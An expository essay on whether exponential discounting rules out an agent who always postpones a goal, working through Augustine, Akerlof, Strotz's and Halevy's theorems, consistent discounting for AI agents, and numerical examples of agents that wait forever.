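# Does exponential discounting rule out an agent that always puts a goal off?

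## What does it mean to want something someday but never today?

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as whether to save, study or see a dentist. The standard model is exponential discounting, which shrinks the weight of a future payoff by the same factor for every period of delay. Economists like the model partly because, under the usual assumptions, people who follow it do not change their plans just because time passes. The model's implications are less clear for someone who wants to do something eventually but never today.

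The best-known case is Augustine's prayer as a young man for chastity and continence, "but not yet", which he recalls in *Confessions*. He was afraid that God would answer too soon and cure him of a desire he would rather satisfy. He was still putting off changing his life perhaps twelve years after a book by Cicero had first made him long for wisdom.

The economist George Akerlof put off mailing a parcel in the same way. Surowiecki (2010), in *Later*, an essay for The New Yorker, describes how Akerlof, then living in India, had to mail to the United States some clothes that his friend Joseph Stiglitz had left behind. He expected the job to take a whole working day, and each morning for more than eight months he decided to send the box the next morning. He finally added the clothes to a shipment that another friend was sending home.

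Both men wanted something to happen and kept delaying it. To tell whether either was inconsistent, we also need to know what each man wanted at each moment for each date.

### Plans, discounting and consistency

A plan is a complete list of what happens on every date, with x₀ today, x₁ tomorrow, and so on. Where the future is uncertain, the list covers each case that might arise, for example "send the box on Thursday if the post office is open, and otherwise on Friday". Some philosophers mean more by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Michael Bratman's view that a rational person is under some pressure to stick to a plan once they adopt it. In the economist's sense, a plan is just an option to compare with other options and carries no such pressure.

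A dated act is an act together with its day, so sending the box on Tuesday and sending it on Wednesday are two different dated acts. "Never" is also an option, the plan in which the act appears on no date. It needs its own place in the ranking because it differs from putting the act off once. Someone who puts off sending the box on Tuesday chooses "not today", which leaves every later date open. Only an unending series of such choices amounts to "never", and the person may not have considered that series as a single option.

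Comparing plans means weighing payoffs that arrive at different times. A discount function D(k) gives the weight that a person now attaches to a payoff k periods away. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the standard version to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. In that version D(k) = (1/(1 + ρ))ᵏ, where ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor δ = 1/(1 + ρ) is a number between 0 and 1, and each period of delay multiplies a payoff's present weight by δ. If δ is 0.9 per day, a payoff tomorrow has 90% of the weight it would have today, a payoff the day after has 81%, and a payoff in thirty days has about 4%.

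Exponential discounted utility ranks plans at time s by the sum

U_s = Σ δ^(t−s) · u(x_t), taken over all dates t from s onward,

where u(x_t) measures how good the outcome on day t is for the person on that day. Both δ and u stay the same at every s. Suppose an act costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 the day after. With δ = 0.9, acting today is worth −6 + 0.9 × 8 = 1.2, acting tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and never acting is worth 0.

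Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and he did not present this as a description of how people choose or as advice. Frederick and colleagues think the model spread so quickly because it was simple and elegant. They add that most economists would admit that a constant u is unrealistic in many situations, since tastes change over a lifetime. The assumption that u is constant is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal for the person who keeps putting things off.

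The property that economists most often associate with exponential discounting is dynamic consistency, also called time consistency. Preferences are dynamically consistent if the ranking of plans for a later time does not change merely because that time arrives. Frederick and colleagues consider two plans with the same outcome today. A person is consistent if they rank the two plans today in the same order as they will rank what remains of them tomorrow. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) defines the property for dated payments. The person has a separate ranking for each date at which they might judge, and time consistency requires all these rankings to agree about any two dated payments. This is distinct from stationarity and time invariance, two related properties that writers often confuse with it. Laibson's lecture slides, *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (2016), define dynamic consistency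 more briefly as agreement between early selves and later selves.

They have to agree about the same act on the same date under the same conditions. Three examples in *Dynamic inconsistency*, a reference page on the wiki of the online rationality forum LessWrong, show how much this matters.

In one of them, a person may come across cheap whisky on Wednesday. On Tuesday the person decides that any bottle bought then should stay shut until the weekend, however strong the urge to open it. On Wednesday the person buys the whisky, feels tempted and drinks it. This is a real inconsistency, because the person had already taken Wednesday's temptation into account when deciding on Tuesday.

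Suppose someone does not want to swim on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday. These attitudes are consistent because they are about swimming on different days. Perhaps the swimmer was too tired from Monday and felt better after a day's rest. To find a conflict, we would need to know what the swimmer thought on Tuesday about swimming on Wednesday.

In the remaining example, a person thinks on Tuesday that cigarettes are worth the money, then learns on Wednesday that smoking causes lung cancer and changes their mind. This too is consistent, because the person's beliefs changed and their preferences between outcomes did not. *Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) makes the general point that new information can change what a consistent planner decides to do, but not how the planner ranks plans that already cover each thing they might learn. "Smoke if it is safe, and stop if it is not" can be the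 better plan on both days. The economist Schilbach includes the same two exceptions in the definition he teaches at MIT, which says that people with consistent preferences follow through on their plans unless they learn something new or circumstances change.

### Three agents, and a harmless case

At least three kinds of people fit the description "wants X someday but never today". Watching what they do will not tell them apart, because on any given day all three may do nothing.

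**Agent A (reversing)** always wants X tomorrow but not today. On Monday she wants to exercise on Tuesday but not on Monday. When Tuesday comes, she wants to exercise on Wednesday but not on Tuesday.

In Laibson's example, exercise costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 later. The person gives full weight to today and half weight to everything after today, with no further discounting. Exercise today is then worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so she skips it. Exercise tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so she plans it. Every later day also has a value of 1, but a small amount of ordinary discounting would make tomorrow the single best day. When tomorrow arrives, the cost counts in full and the value is −2 again. On Monday she prefers exercising on Tuesday to not exercising on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she prefers the opposite, so her two rankings disagree about the same act on the same day.

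Akerlof's box fits this pattern closely, since every morning he decided to send it the next morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a saver who also fits it. She wants a decent retirement, but as each chance to save approaches, she prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence before she starts saving.

**Agent B (no best date)** never changes how he ranks dates. For every date, he thinks some later date is better, and he ranks "never" last. On both Monday and Tuesday, he thinks Wednesday is a better day than Tuesday to open his bottle of wine, and Thursday is better than Wednesday.

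The wine example comes from the philosopher John Pollock, whom Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when one should drink it. Suppose the bottle is worth 1/2 if B opens it on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, 3/4 on day 3 and so on, and 0 if he never opens it. No day is best, because whatever day he picks, he would have done better to wait one day longer. But if he always waits another day, he gets 0, which is worse than opening it on day 1.

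A similar agent appears in the economic theory of saving. If people do not discount the future and their savings earn a positive return, it can seem best at every date to save everything and consume later. Tjalling Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Some economists have used it to argue that people must discount the future. Frederick and colleagues reply that the paradox depends on the unrealistic assumptions that people live forever and that extra consumption stays nearly as valuable however much they already have.

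**Agent C (undated want)** wants X to happen at some time but, for each day, wants X not to happen on that day. On Monday, for example, she wants to give a farewell party at some point, but for every date on the calendar, she already wants the party not to be on that date.

C has all of these wants at once, so the example doesn't depend on her changing her mind. Unlike B, she hasn't ranked the dates. She may have no view on whether Thursday is better than Wednesday, and she may or may not prefer a party on Thursday to no party at all. Each of her wants about a single day is compatible with her wanting a party, because the party could be on another day. But her wants can't all be satisfied together, because a party has to happen on some day. The argument that anyone who never wants to die today must want to live forever starts from wants with this structure.

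C resembles a person who wants to write a good book, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman. The book takes many sessions of work, and missing any one of them would not prevent it. In many of those sessions the writer would prefer to do something else, because one session matters so little. If the writer gave in every time, there would be no book. C's case is sharper because the party fails to happen only if every day goes by without it, whereas no exact number of missed sessions ruins the book. At every session, the writer would also rather work than end up with no book, a preference that C may lack.

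In another case, which is harmless and probably the most common, someone does not want X today because of her current circumstances, but expects them to change and expects to want X then. For example, on Monday she is tired and does not want to swim, but she wants to swim on Thursday, when she expects to have rested. If she has rested by Thursday, she swims. If she never gets any rest, she may never swim, but she has not reversed herself, because her plan was always to swim once she had rested.

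This can look like a reversal when the options are described too briefly. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. He had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so he wants a glass today. He also knows that he will have wine in nine days, so he prefers none on the tenth day. Both preferences come from one steady taste for occasional wine, and his later self will agree with him about the tenth day. They look like a change of taste when the description leaves out what he drinks on the days before and after.

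Asking these people on Monday whether they want X to happen on Tuesday helps tell them apart. A says yes, but will change their mind when Tuesday comes. B thinks Tuesday is better than Monday, but already prefers Wednesday to Tuesday. C wants X not to happen on Tuesday either. The tired swimmer says it depends on a condition, and names it.

Augustine is harder to place than Akerlof. Crawford lists his prayer among sayings that one would never hear from a time-consistent planner, because for such a planner, other things equal, whatever is worth doing next year is worth even more now. But other things may not have been equal. A man who preferred "some years of pleasure, then chastity" to both immediate chastity and no chastity could have said the same prayer, and he would have been consistent if he changed his life when the years were up. One prayer therefore doesn't show a reversal. The years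 of delay are better evidence, and so is the excuse Augustine reports. He had believed he was waiting because he had found nothing certain to guide him, which would make his the harmless case. Then, by his own account, the certainty came and he still held back. This suggests he was like Agent A, although a man like B, for whom one more year always seemed better, would have left much the same record.

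The three agents each break a different principle. A breaks dynamic consistency. B's ranking is the same every day, so he is dynamically consistent, but he violates the assumption that there is a best date to choose. C's wants conflict with agglomeration, the principle that whoever wants each of several things should want them all together. Combining her wants about single days would mean wanting the party never to happen, but she wants it to happen. So there is no single answer to whether exponential discounting forbids wanting something someday but never today. For A, the answer depends on whether rankings stay the same as time passes, and for B, on whether one unchanging ranking can lack a best date. C raises a prior difficulty, because exponential discounting is a way of ranking plans, and so far she has only a list of wants.

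## Does exponential discounting guarantee that plans are kept?

A person who follows the whole exponential model keeps her plans unless she learns something new. But economists often use "exponential discounting" to mean only that the weights shrink by a constant factor, and such weights don't stop Agent A from changing her mind every morning. A person can also be consistent without exponential weights. The theorem that tied consistency to exponential discounting helps explain both points.

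### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a period and picks the plan that looks best today. He asked whether she will still want to follow the rest of the plan when she reconsiders it, even if everything has turned out as she expected.

In Strotz's model, the person at time τ values a plan by adding up λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) over all dates t. C(t) is what she consumes at date t, and λ is a discount function like D, so it depends only on how far away the date is. Strotz illustrated the difference between u and λ with the pleasure of drinking champagne on September 26. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, that reason belongs in u and stays the same as the day approaches, whereas a reason based on the date's distance from today belongs in λ, and its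 force can change daily.

When the person reconsiders, u is the same, but every date is closer and has a new weight. Her old plan is still best if the weights of the remaining dates keep their proportions. The weights of two dates that are k and k + 1 days away have the ratio D(k+1)/D(k). A day later, the same dates are k − 1 and k days away, and the ratio is D(k)/D(k−1). These ratios match for every k only if each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, so that D(k) = δᵏ. Strotz called this the "harmony case". It includes people who don't discount at all (δ = 1).

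Under any non-exponential weighting by delay, an agent can reverse its plan. Skalse and Abate give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), using the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Buying a gym membership today has a value of −1, exercising tomorrow has a value of −16, and the benefit the day after has a value of 30. Today, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats staying at home. Tomorrow, after the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home without using it.

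Strotz extended his result to cases where u depends on past consumption, future consumption or almost anything else, as long as u does not depend on the date of evaluation, τ. Agent A's u depends on τ, so the result does not cover Agent A.

### Moving the payments and moving the judge

Later writers often restated Strotz's result as a defence of stationarity, the condition that delaying two options equally doesn't change which one a person prefers. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophical paper, objects that stationarity concerns preferences held at a single moment. Reversing a preference requires a change between two moments, so violating stationarity isn't enough to produce a reversal.

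Halevy sorted this out by defining three properties, which differ in what moves and what stays put.

| Property | Date of judging | Dates of the two payments | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | stays | both move by the same amount | same preference |
| Time invariance | moves | both move along with it | same preference |
| Time consistency | moves | stay | same preference |

He proved that any two of these imply the third. Suppose that on day 0 a person prefers $110 on day 11 to $100 on day 10, and that her preferences are stationary and time-invariant. By time invariance, on day 10 she prefers $110 on day 21 to $100 on day 20. By stationarity, moving both payments ten days earlier doesn't change her preference. So on day 10 she still prefers $110 on day 11 to $100 on day 10, as time consistency requires. The other two parts of the proof work the same way.

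If time invariance holds, a person is consistent exactly when her preferences are stationary. Economists often treated consistency and stationarity as the same property because most of them took time invariance for granted.

Without time invariance, stationarity doesn't prevent reversals. Suppose a person has a daily discount factor of 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, and can have 10 on Wednesday or 12 on Thursday. On Monday these are worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and 12 × 0.9³ ≈ 8.75, so she prefers to wait for Thursday. On Tuesday they are worth 5 and 3, so she prefers Wednesday. Each day's ranking is exponential and stationary, but she changes her mind about the same two payments.

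Some people's preferences seem to be stationary but still change over time. Halevy asked economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. In the first session, they made this choice for $100 available immediately and for $100 available in four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, when the $100 was available immediately. Of the 117 students in his main analysis, 25 had stationary preferences but were inconsistent. In the first session they wanted the same compensation for a week's wait whether it began immediately or in four weeks, but in week 4 they wanted a different amount. Another 15 were consistent without being stationary. Only 12 had time-invariant preferences that weren't stationary, which is the combination the textbook account of inconsistency relies on, and 3 of those 12 were biased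 toward the present.

An experiment with a single session would have missed the 25 students. Some of them may have been short of cash on one of the two days, so Halevy set aside the students who had always taken the immediate $100 in one of the sessions, as people short of cash might. Among the rest, 53 made stationary choices, and 15 of those were still inconsistent.

Schwarz objects that the theorem tacitly assumes that how someone ranks payments on different dates doesn't depend on what comes before and after them. His occasional wine drinker violates this assumption, because she wants a glass only if she had none the day before. Schwarz thinks that if the options are whole histories, past as well as future, and we restate time invariance to fit, then time invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity. The objection matters for habits and for anything people like to vary, but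 it has less force for a one-off act such as mailing a box.

### Agent A's exponential weights

We can give Agent A weights that look exponential. Suppose that on any day she values doing X that day at −1, doing it in k days at 10 × 0.9ᵏ, and never doing it at 0. The table shows, for three successive days, how she values doing X on each date.

| X happens on | Judged on Monday | Judged on Tuesday | Judged on Wednesday |
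|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1 | | |
| Tuesday | 9 | −1 | |
| Wednesday | 8.1 | 9 | −1 |
| Thursday | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her preferences are time-invariant, because each column has the same numbers moved down a row. They aren't stationary, because on Monday she prefers doing X on Tuesday to doing it on Wednesday, by 9 to 8.1, but if both dates move a day earlier, she prefers the later one, Tuesday, to Monday, by 9 to −1. By Halevy's theorem, her preferences must then be inconsistent. On Monday she would much rather do X on Tuesday than never do it, but when Tuesday comes she would rather never do it than do it that day.

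If A does what seems best each day, she never does X. Every day she expects something worth 9, and she ends up with 0. Strotz called this the "mañana effect" and noted that people will pay to bind themselves in advance, for instance by choosing a savings plan with poor interest. On Monday, A would give up almost anything worth less than 9 to make sure she does X on Tuesday.

Webb (2016), in *Continuous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a saver who plans to start in six months and, six months later, again plans to start in six months. An observer who saw only the saver's behaviour might think it consistent, because it never changes. The inconsistency appears only when we compare the behaviour with the plans.

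From tomorrow onward, A's values fall by exactly 10% a day, as the exponential model requires, but her value for today doesn't fit. If X were worth 10 whenever it happened, doing it today would be worth 10, and she would do it at once. If it were worth −1 whenever it happened, doing it tomorrow would be worth −0.9 and never doing it would be best, so she wouldn't want to do it someday. Instead, she counts X as 10 while it is in the future and as −1 when the day comes to do it. Her u therefore depends on the day on which she judges, which Strotz ruled out.

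In a milder version of the case, where doing X today is worth 1 instead of −1, the delay comes from the weights. We could describe A as someone who always values X at 10 but gives today a weight of 0.1, tomorrow 0.9 and the next day 0.81. In a footnote, Strotz mentions weights that rise after the present. He thought they would produce a kind of miser, who saves for a planned expense and keeps postponing it.

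The full exponential model excludes both versions. Take two plans, x and y, that are identical before some later date r. Their values at time s then differ only in what happens from r onward, and

U_s(x) − U_s(y) = δ^(r−s) · [U_r(x) − U_r(y)].

The number δ^(r−s) is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. Whichever plan is better at s is also better at r. The proof requires δ and u to be the same on both days and the sums to be finite.

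In the earlier example, the act costs 6 and brings 8 the next day, with δ = 0.9. Between Monday and Tuesday, the value of acting on Tuesday rises from 1.08 to 1.2, and that of acting on Wednesday rises from 0.972 to 1.08. Both values grow by the same proportion and never acting is still worth 0, so the order of the three options stays the same.

### Consistency without exponential weights

The proof also works if u varies with the calendar, as it does for someone who values champagne more on her birthday. Both u and the weights may depend on the date being evaluated, as long as they don't depend on when she is asked.

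Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that the shape of the discount curve matters much less than whether people tie it to dates or to delays. He imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10% a year until 2015 and 5% a year from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her to become more patient. He can keep to that plan because in 2014 he will still apply 5% to the year from 2015 to 2016. He would have trouble keeping to it only if, each year, he applied 10% to the next seven years.

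Even a hyperbolic curve doesn't make people reverse their plans if its weights are tied to dates. On Rasmusen's curve, the weight of year t, seen from year 0, is 1/(1 + 0.1t). Suppose two people use this curve, one tying the weights to dates and the other to delays. At year 0, their rankings are identical. Each can have 100 in year 2 or 109 in year 3. Seen from year 0, a payment in year 3 has about 92.3% of the weight of one in year 2, so the 109 counts as 100.6 and both plan to wait. When year 2 arrives, the first person's weights are the same, so that person still waits. For the second person, year 3 is now one year away and has 90.9% of the weight of the present, so the 109 counts as only 99.1 and that person takes the 100.

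Rasmusen calls all date-based weighting "exponential", even when the rate varies. Under the narrower definition, which requires a constant δ, his plan for his daughter is consistent but not exponential.

The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which weights are consistent. They allow an agent to have a new list of weights at every age. If d_t^k is the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t, the agent is consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

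d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for every t from k onward.

In other words, each later list must be a rescaled copy of the original one. Rescaling multiplies every plan's value by the same positive number, so it can't change which plan is best. If a later list isn't a rescaled copy, the relative weight of at least one pair of dates has changed. We can then choose a reward for each of those dates so that the two rewards are equally good under the old list but not under the new one.

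Lattimore and Hutter's fixed-lifetime agent gives a weight of 1 to rewards on every date before some date m and no weight to rewards from m on. If m is day 10, the agent on day 1 prefers a reward of 2 on day 9 to a reward of 1 on day 8. Delaying both by a day reverses the preference, because a reward on day 10 has no weight, so the agent isn't stationary. It isn't time-invariant either, since nine days of life remain on day 1 and only two on day 8. But the agent never changes how it ranks rewards on any two dates still to come. Lattimore and Hutter see the need to know the lifetime in advance as a practical drawback.

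Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, drops the assumption that value splits into a weight and a utility. A person can add up any function of what she consumes and when, and still be consistent, as long as the date of the decision only rescales the total. Her tastes may even change as she ages, provided that she foresees the change.

Skalse and Abate nevertheless call exponential discounting the only consistent form, because they define a discount function as a function of delay alone and so assume time invariance from the start. Webb makes the same assumption when he proves that consistency is equivalent to exponential discounting for people whose weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter get the same result by adding the assumption to their own theorem. Under time invariance, the list of weights slides forward one date each day, so tomorrow's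 weight for date t + 1 equals today's weight for date t. Consistency requires tomorrow's list to be a rescaled copy of today's, so today's weights for dates t and t + 1 must have the same ratio for every t, which makes the weights exponential.

This distinction also applies to groups. Suppose two partners have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and decide together by averaging their weights. Their joint weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and about 0.43, which aren't exponential even though each partner's are. The partners will break their plans if they restart this list of weights every year, but they can keep them if they tie each weight to a fixed calendar year. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* argues more generally that a group with no dictator cannot have stationary preferences but may have time-consistent ones if it gives up time invariance.

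### Agents that never stop waiting

Lattimore and Hutter also show how much harm inconsistent weights can do. In their example, an agent can take a reward at any step or move on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, as with Agent B's wine. The agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later ones.

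At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on, intending to take the 2/3. At the second step, the 3/4 available at the third step is within its horizon, so it moves on again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent earns nothing.

B would do the same with his wine, but for a different reason. He ranks the third day above the second from the start, while the constant-horizon agent first ranks the second step above the third, because the third is still beyond its horizon, and then reverses this ranking. A fixed-lifetime agent who cares equally about the first ten steps would plan to take 10/11 at the tenth step and would do so. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and about 0.583, so it waits for the third and takes it.

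Many game-playing programs use a constant horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because in few games does waiting repeatedly bring a slightly larger reward. They also prove that weights close to consistent ones cause only limited harm, so rounding errors in an exponential agent's weights won't ruin its plans.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which an agent kept putting off a goal, though the agent discounted hyperbolically, not exponentially. At each step the agent could take 4 points or continue along a six-step route that gave nothing until the last step, which gave 1,000. The agent knew all this and planned up to ten steps ahead. In one version, at each of 200 steps, it planned to take the 4 points now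 and start the route at the next step. It never started the route, and it scored 792 points in total. Agents that followed the route throughout scored 33,000.

The weights in that run were supposed to be 1/(1 + κk), with κ = 1.8. The reported settings are puzzling, because a larger κ should make an agent less patient, yet the agents with κ above 1.8 were the ones that took the route. By the printed formula, an agent gains by putting the route off one step only when κ is about 8 or more. The run illustrates how endless delay works, but its value of κ is not a reliable guide to how steep the discounting has to be.

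Exponential agents in the same simulation always kept to the plan they had made a step earlier. So did an agent with weights of t^(−1.01), where t is the step number counted from the start of the run. That agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes took the long route, and finally took it all the time. Its weights were tied to dates, so these changes in behaviour did not reverse any earlier plan.

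### When a change of plan proves inconsistency

In a simulation we can see the agent's plans and weights. With people we see a choice and sometimes a later change to it, but we don't know what they learned in between.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, discuss a well-known snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About half of the people picked a healthy snack when choosing a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky construct a population of consistent people who would make the same choices, so the switch is not clear evidence of inconsistency.

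Suppose that on the day each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit and a 20% chance of feeling stuffed and preferring the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because the expected advantage of the unhealthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about half choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. Everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack, although nobody has been inconsistent.

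Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as how much work to do today, where a person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. It also covers any choice between two options. If we know a person's full ranking in advance, we can rule out consistent preferences combined with correct expectations only if the person prefers one option beforehand and is certain to prefer the other when the time comes. A reversal that happens 99 times in 100 isn't enough, because the remaining case might matter enough to justify the original choice. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices that has found a certain reversal.

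Estimates of how biased people are toward the present have the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, a person plans to split a task equally between two days but on average does 45% of it on the first day. The estimated weight on the future relative to the present ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what we assume the person learned and when. A value of 1 would mean no bias, and Laibson's reluctant exerciser had a value of ½. Researchers can get better estimates if they can compare the task with something whose value to the person doesn't change in the meantime, such as money in the distant future.

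Agent A does meet the strict test. Her table is the same every day, so her reversal is certain and new information can't explain it. Akerlof comes close to meeting it. An unexpectedly busy morning could explain one delay, but a consistent person with correct expectations would need extraordinarily bad luck to keep delaying for more than eight months. He might instead have kept underestimating how busy the next day would be. Strack and Taubinsky also count that kind of error as a departure from their benchmark, so even a certain reversal doesn't show whether a person's preferences changed or their expectations were wrong.

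*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) makes use of this ambiguity in a model of credit markets. Borrowers draw a new discount factor at random in every period. They are still consistent, because they plan for each possible draw and then follow the plan. The person whose δ fell from 0.9 on Monday to 0.5 on Tuesday had no plan for the change. On Monday she ranked Wednesday and Thursday as if her δ would stay at 0.9.

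Suppose someone faces the act that lowers her utility by 6 today and raises it by 8 the next day, and her discount factor is 0.9 on patient days and 0.5 on impatient ones. Acting is worth 1.2 on a patient day and −2 on an impatient one, so her best plan is to act on the first patient day. If she expects half her days to be patient but all of them turn out impatient, she will never act. She will have misjudged how often she would be patient, but she will not have reversed a preference, since she always ranked waiting above acting on an impatient day.

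At the extreme, a borrower is sure they will be patient in future but is always impatient when the time comes. Chatterjee and Garrett show that this borrower has the same preferences and beliefs as the fully naive, present-biased borrower of earlier models, but the policy conclusions differ. In the earlier work, people borrow too much and repay too late, judged by their long-run preferences, which suggests a case for regulation. Chatterjee and Garrett judge borrowers by their actual discount factors and often find that consumption comes too late. If borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more about them than lenders do cannot make them better off.

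## Can a fully consistent exponential discounter still put X off forever?

A consistent person may delay X forever because she misjudges the future, as Chatterjee and Garrett's borrowers can. But she may also do so while foreseeing everything correctly and ranking the dates in the same order every day, when waiting raises the value of X faster than discounting reduces it.

### When X is always worth the same

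Suppose X is worth v on whatever day the agent does it, counting all its later effects. If her daily discount factor δ is below 1, doing X in t days is worth δᵗ·v today, and never doing it is worth 0.

If v is positive, δᵗ·v shrinks as t grows, so the best date is today. If v is negative, a later date beats today, but every date is worth less than 0, so never doing X is best. Doing X later rather than today can't be best in either case.

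The act that costs 6 and brings 8 the next day has a v of 1.2 when δ = 0.9, so she should do it today. If it brought only 6, v would be −0.6. Doing it would be worth −0.54 tomorrow and about −0.03 in thirty days, so she would rather do it in thirty days than today. She would most prefer never to do it, which is worth 0, though she might tell her friends that she wants to put it off.

This is why Crawford (2015), in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, thinks one would never hear an exponential discounter say "Next month, I'll start saving for retirement." But he adds the proviso "other things equal", and often they aren't. An exponential discounter who is getting a pay rise next month may have a good reason to start saving then, and could say so.

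The argument also needs δ to be below 1. Without discounting, a constant positive payoff is worth v whenever she does X, so she is indifferent between all dates. She could then put X off forever and end up with 0 instead of v, even though she never chose an option she ranked below another that day.

### A button that pays more each day

Now suppose the payoff depends on the date, so that X is worth v_t on day t. The agent is still consistent, because Strotz's result allows u to vary with the calendar date, as when champagne is worth more on a birthday.

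If a button works only once and gives t units to someone who presses it after t days, then without discounting there is no best day to press it. Waiting one more day always gives one more unit, but never pressing the button gives nothing.

With δ = 0.9, the agent values pressing on day t at t × 0.9ᵗ on day 0. The table shows how it values pressing on some of these dates, as judged on day 0 and on day 9.

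| Press on day | Payoff | Judged on day 0 | Judged on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | |
| 5 | 5 | 2.95 | |
| 9 | 9 | 3.49 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.49 | 9.00 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.45 | 8.91 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.43 | 6.28 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Days 9 and 10 tie for best, since 0.9 × 10 is exactly 9. She still ranks the days the same way when day 9 arrives, so she can press then or wait one more day. On day 10, pressing gives her 10 units and waiting another day is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so she presses.

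This exponential discounter therefore spends more than a week wanting to press the button someday but not today. She never changes her mind, and she does eventually press it. Crawford's proviso fails here because pressing later brings a larger reward.

For any δ below 1, waiting from day t to day t + 1 is worthwhile as long as δ × (t + 1) is greater than t, which holds until t reaches δ/(1 − δ). The best dates are days 9 and 10 with δ = 0.9, days 99 and 100 with δ = 0.99, and days 999 and 1,000 with δ = 0.999. The best date moves further away as the agent becomes more patient, and there is no best date when δ reaches 1.

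### Payoffs that outgrow the discount

As long as payoffs are positive, waiting one more day is better if the payoff will grow by more than the agent's discount rate, ρ = 1/0.9 − 1 ≈ 11.1%, and worse if it will grow by less. The button's payoff doubles between days 1 and 2, so waiting is better on day 1. Between days 9 and 10 it grows by only 11.1%, the same as ρ, so on day 9 she is indifferent between pressing the button and waiting a day.

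If the value of the goal always grows faster than the discount rate ρ, waiting another day is always better than stopping. Suppose Agent B has a bottle worth 10 if he opens it on Monday, and its value grows by 10% a day. His daily discount factor δ is 0.95, so ρ is about 5.3%. Each day he waits raises the bottle's discounted value by 4.5% (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045).

| B opens the bottle on | Judged on Monday | Judged on Tuesday | Judged on Wednesday |
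|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10.00 | | |
| Tuesday | 10.45 | 11.00 | |
| Wednesday | 10.92 | 11.50 | 12.10 |
| Thursday | 11.41 | 12.01 | 12.64 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column's values are the previous column's divided by 0.95, so B ranks the dates in the same order every day, always preferring a later date to an earlier one. If he waits whenever waiting is better, he never opens the bottle and gets 0, although he could have had 10 on Monday.

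B meets every condition of the exponential model. His δ is constant, the bottle's worth on a given date doesn't depend on when he judges it, and every plan has a finite value. But for every plan, another has a higher value.

Suppose a payoff grows at a constant rate. If the rate is below ρ, it is best to act today. If it equals ρ, all dates are equally good. If it is above ρ, no date is best. For example, if a bottle improved by 5% a day, B would open it on Monday. A best date in the future, like the button's, requires growth that starts above ρ and later falls below it, so a constant rate can't produce one.

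In *The Doubling Box*, a post on LessWrong, a sealed box holds tokens that buy utility, and its contents double every day until its immortal owner opens it. An exponential discounter with δ above 1/2 always prefers to wait, and she opens the box at once only if her δ is below 1/2.

Waiting forever can leave an agent with a loss as well as no prize. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at each step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. An agent that believes in an infinite horizon keeps maintaining the reservoir and never taps it. Suppose the reservoir holds 10 today, upkeep takes 1 a day and δ is 0.9. Tapping it today gives 10, while maintaining it today and tapping it tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. The advantage of waiting grows every day, so the agent never taps the reservoir. Its upkeep, discounted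 to today, totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which leaves it with −10 instead of the 10 it could have had.

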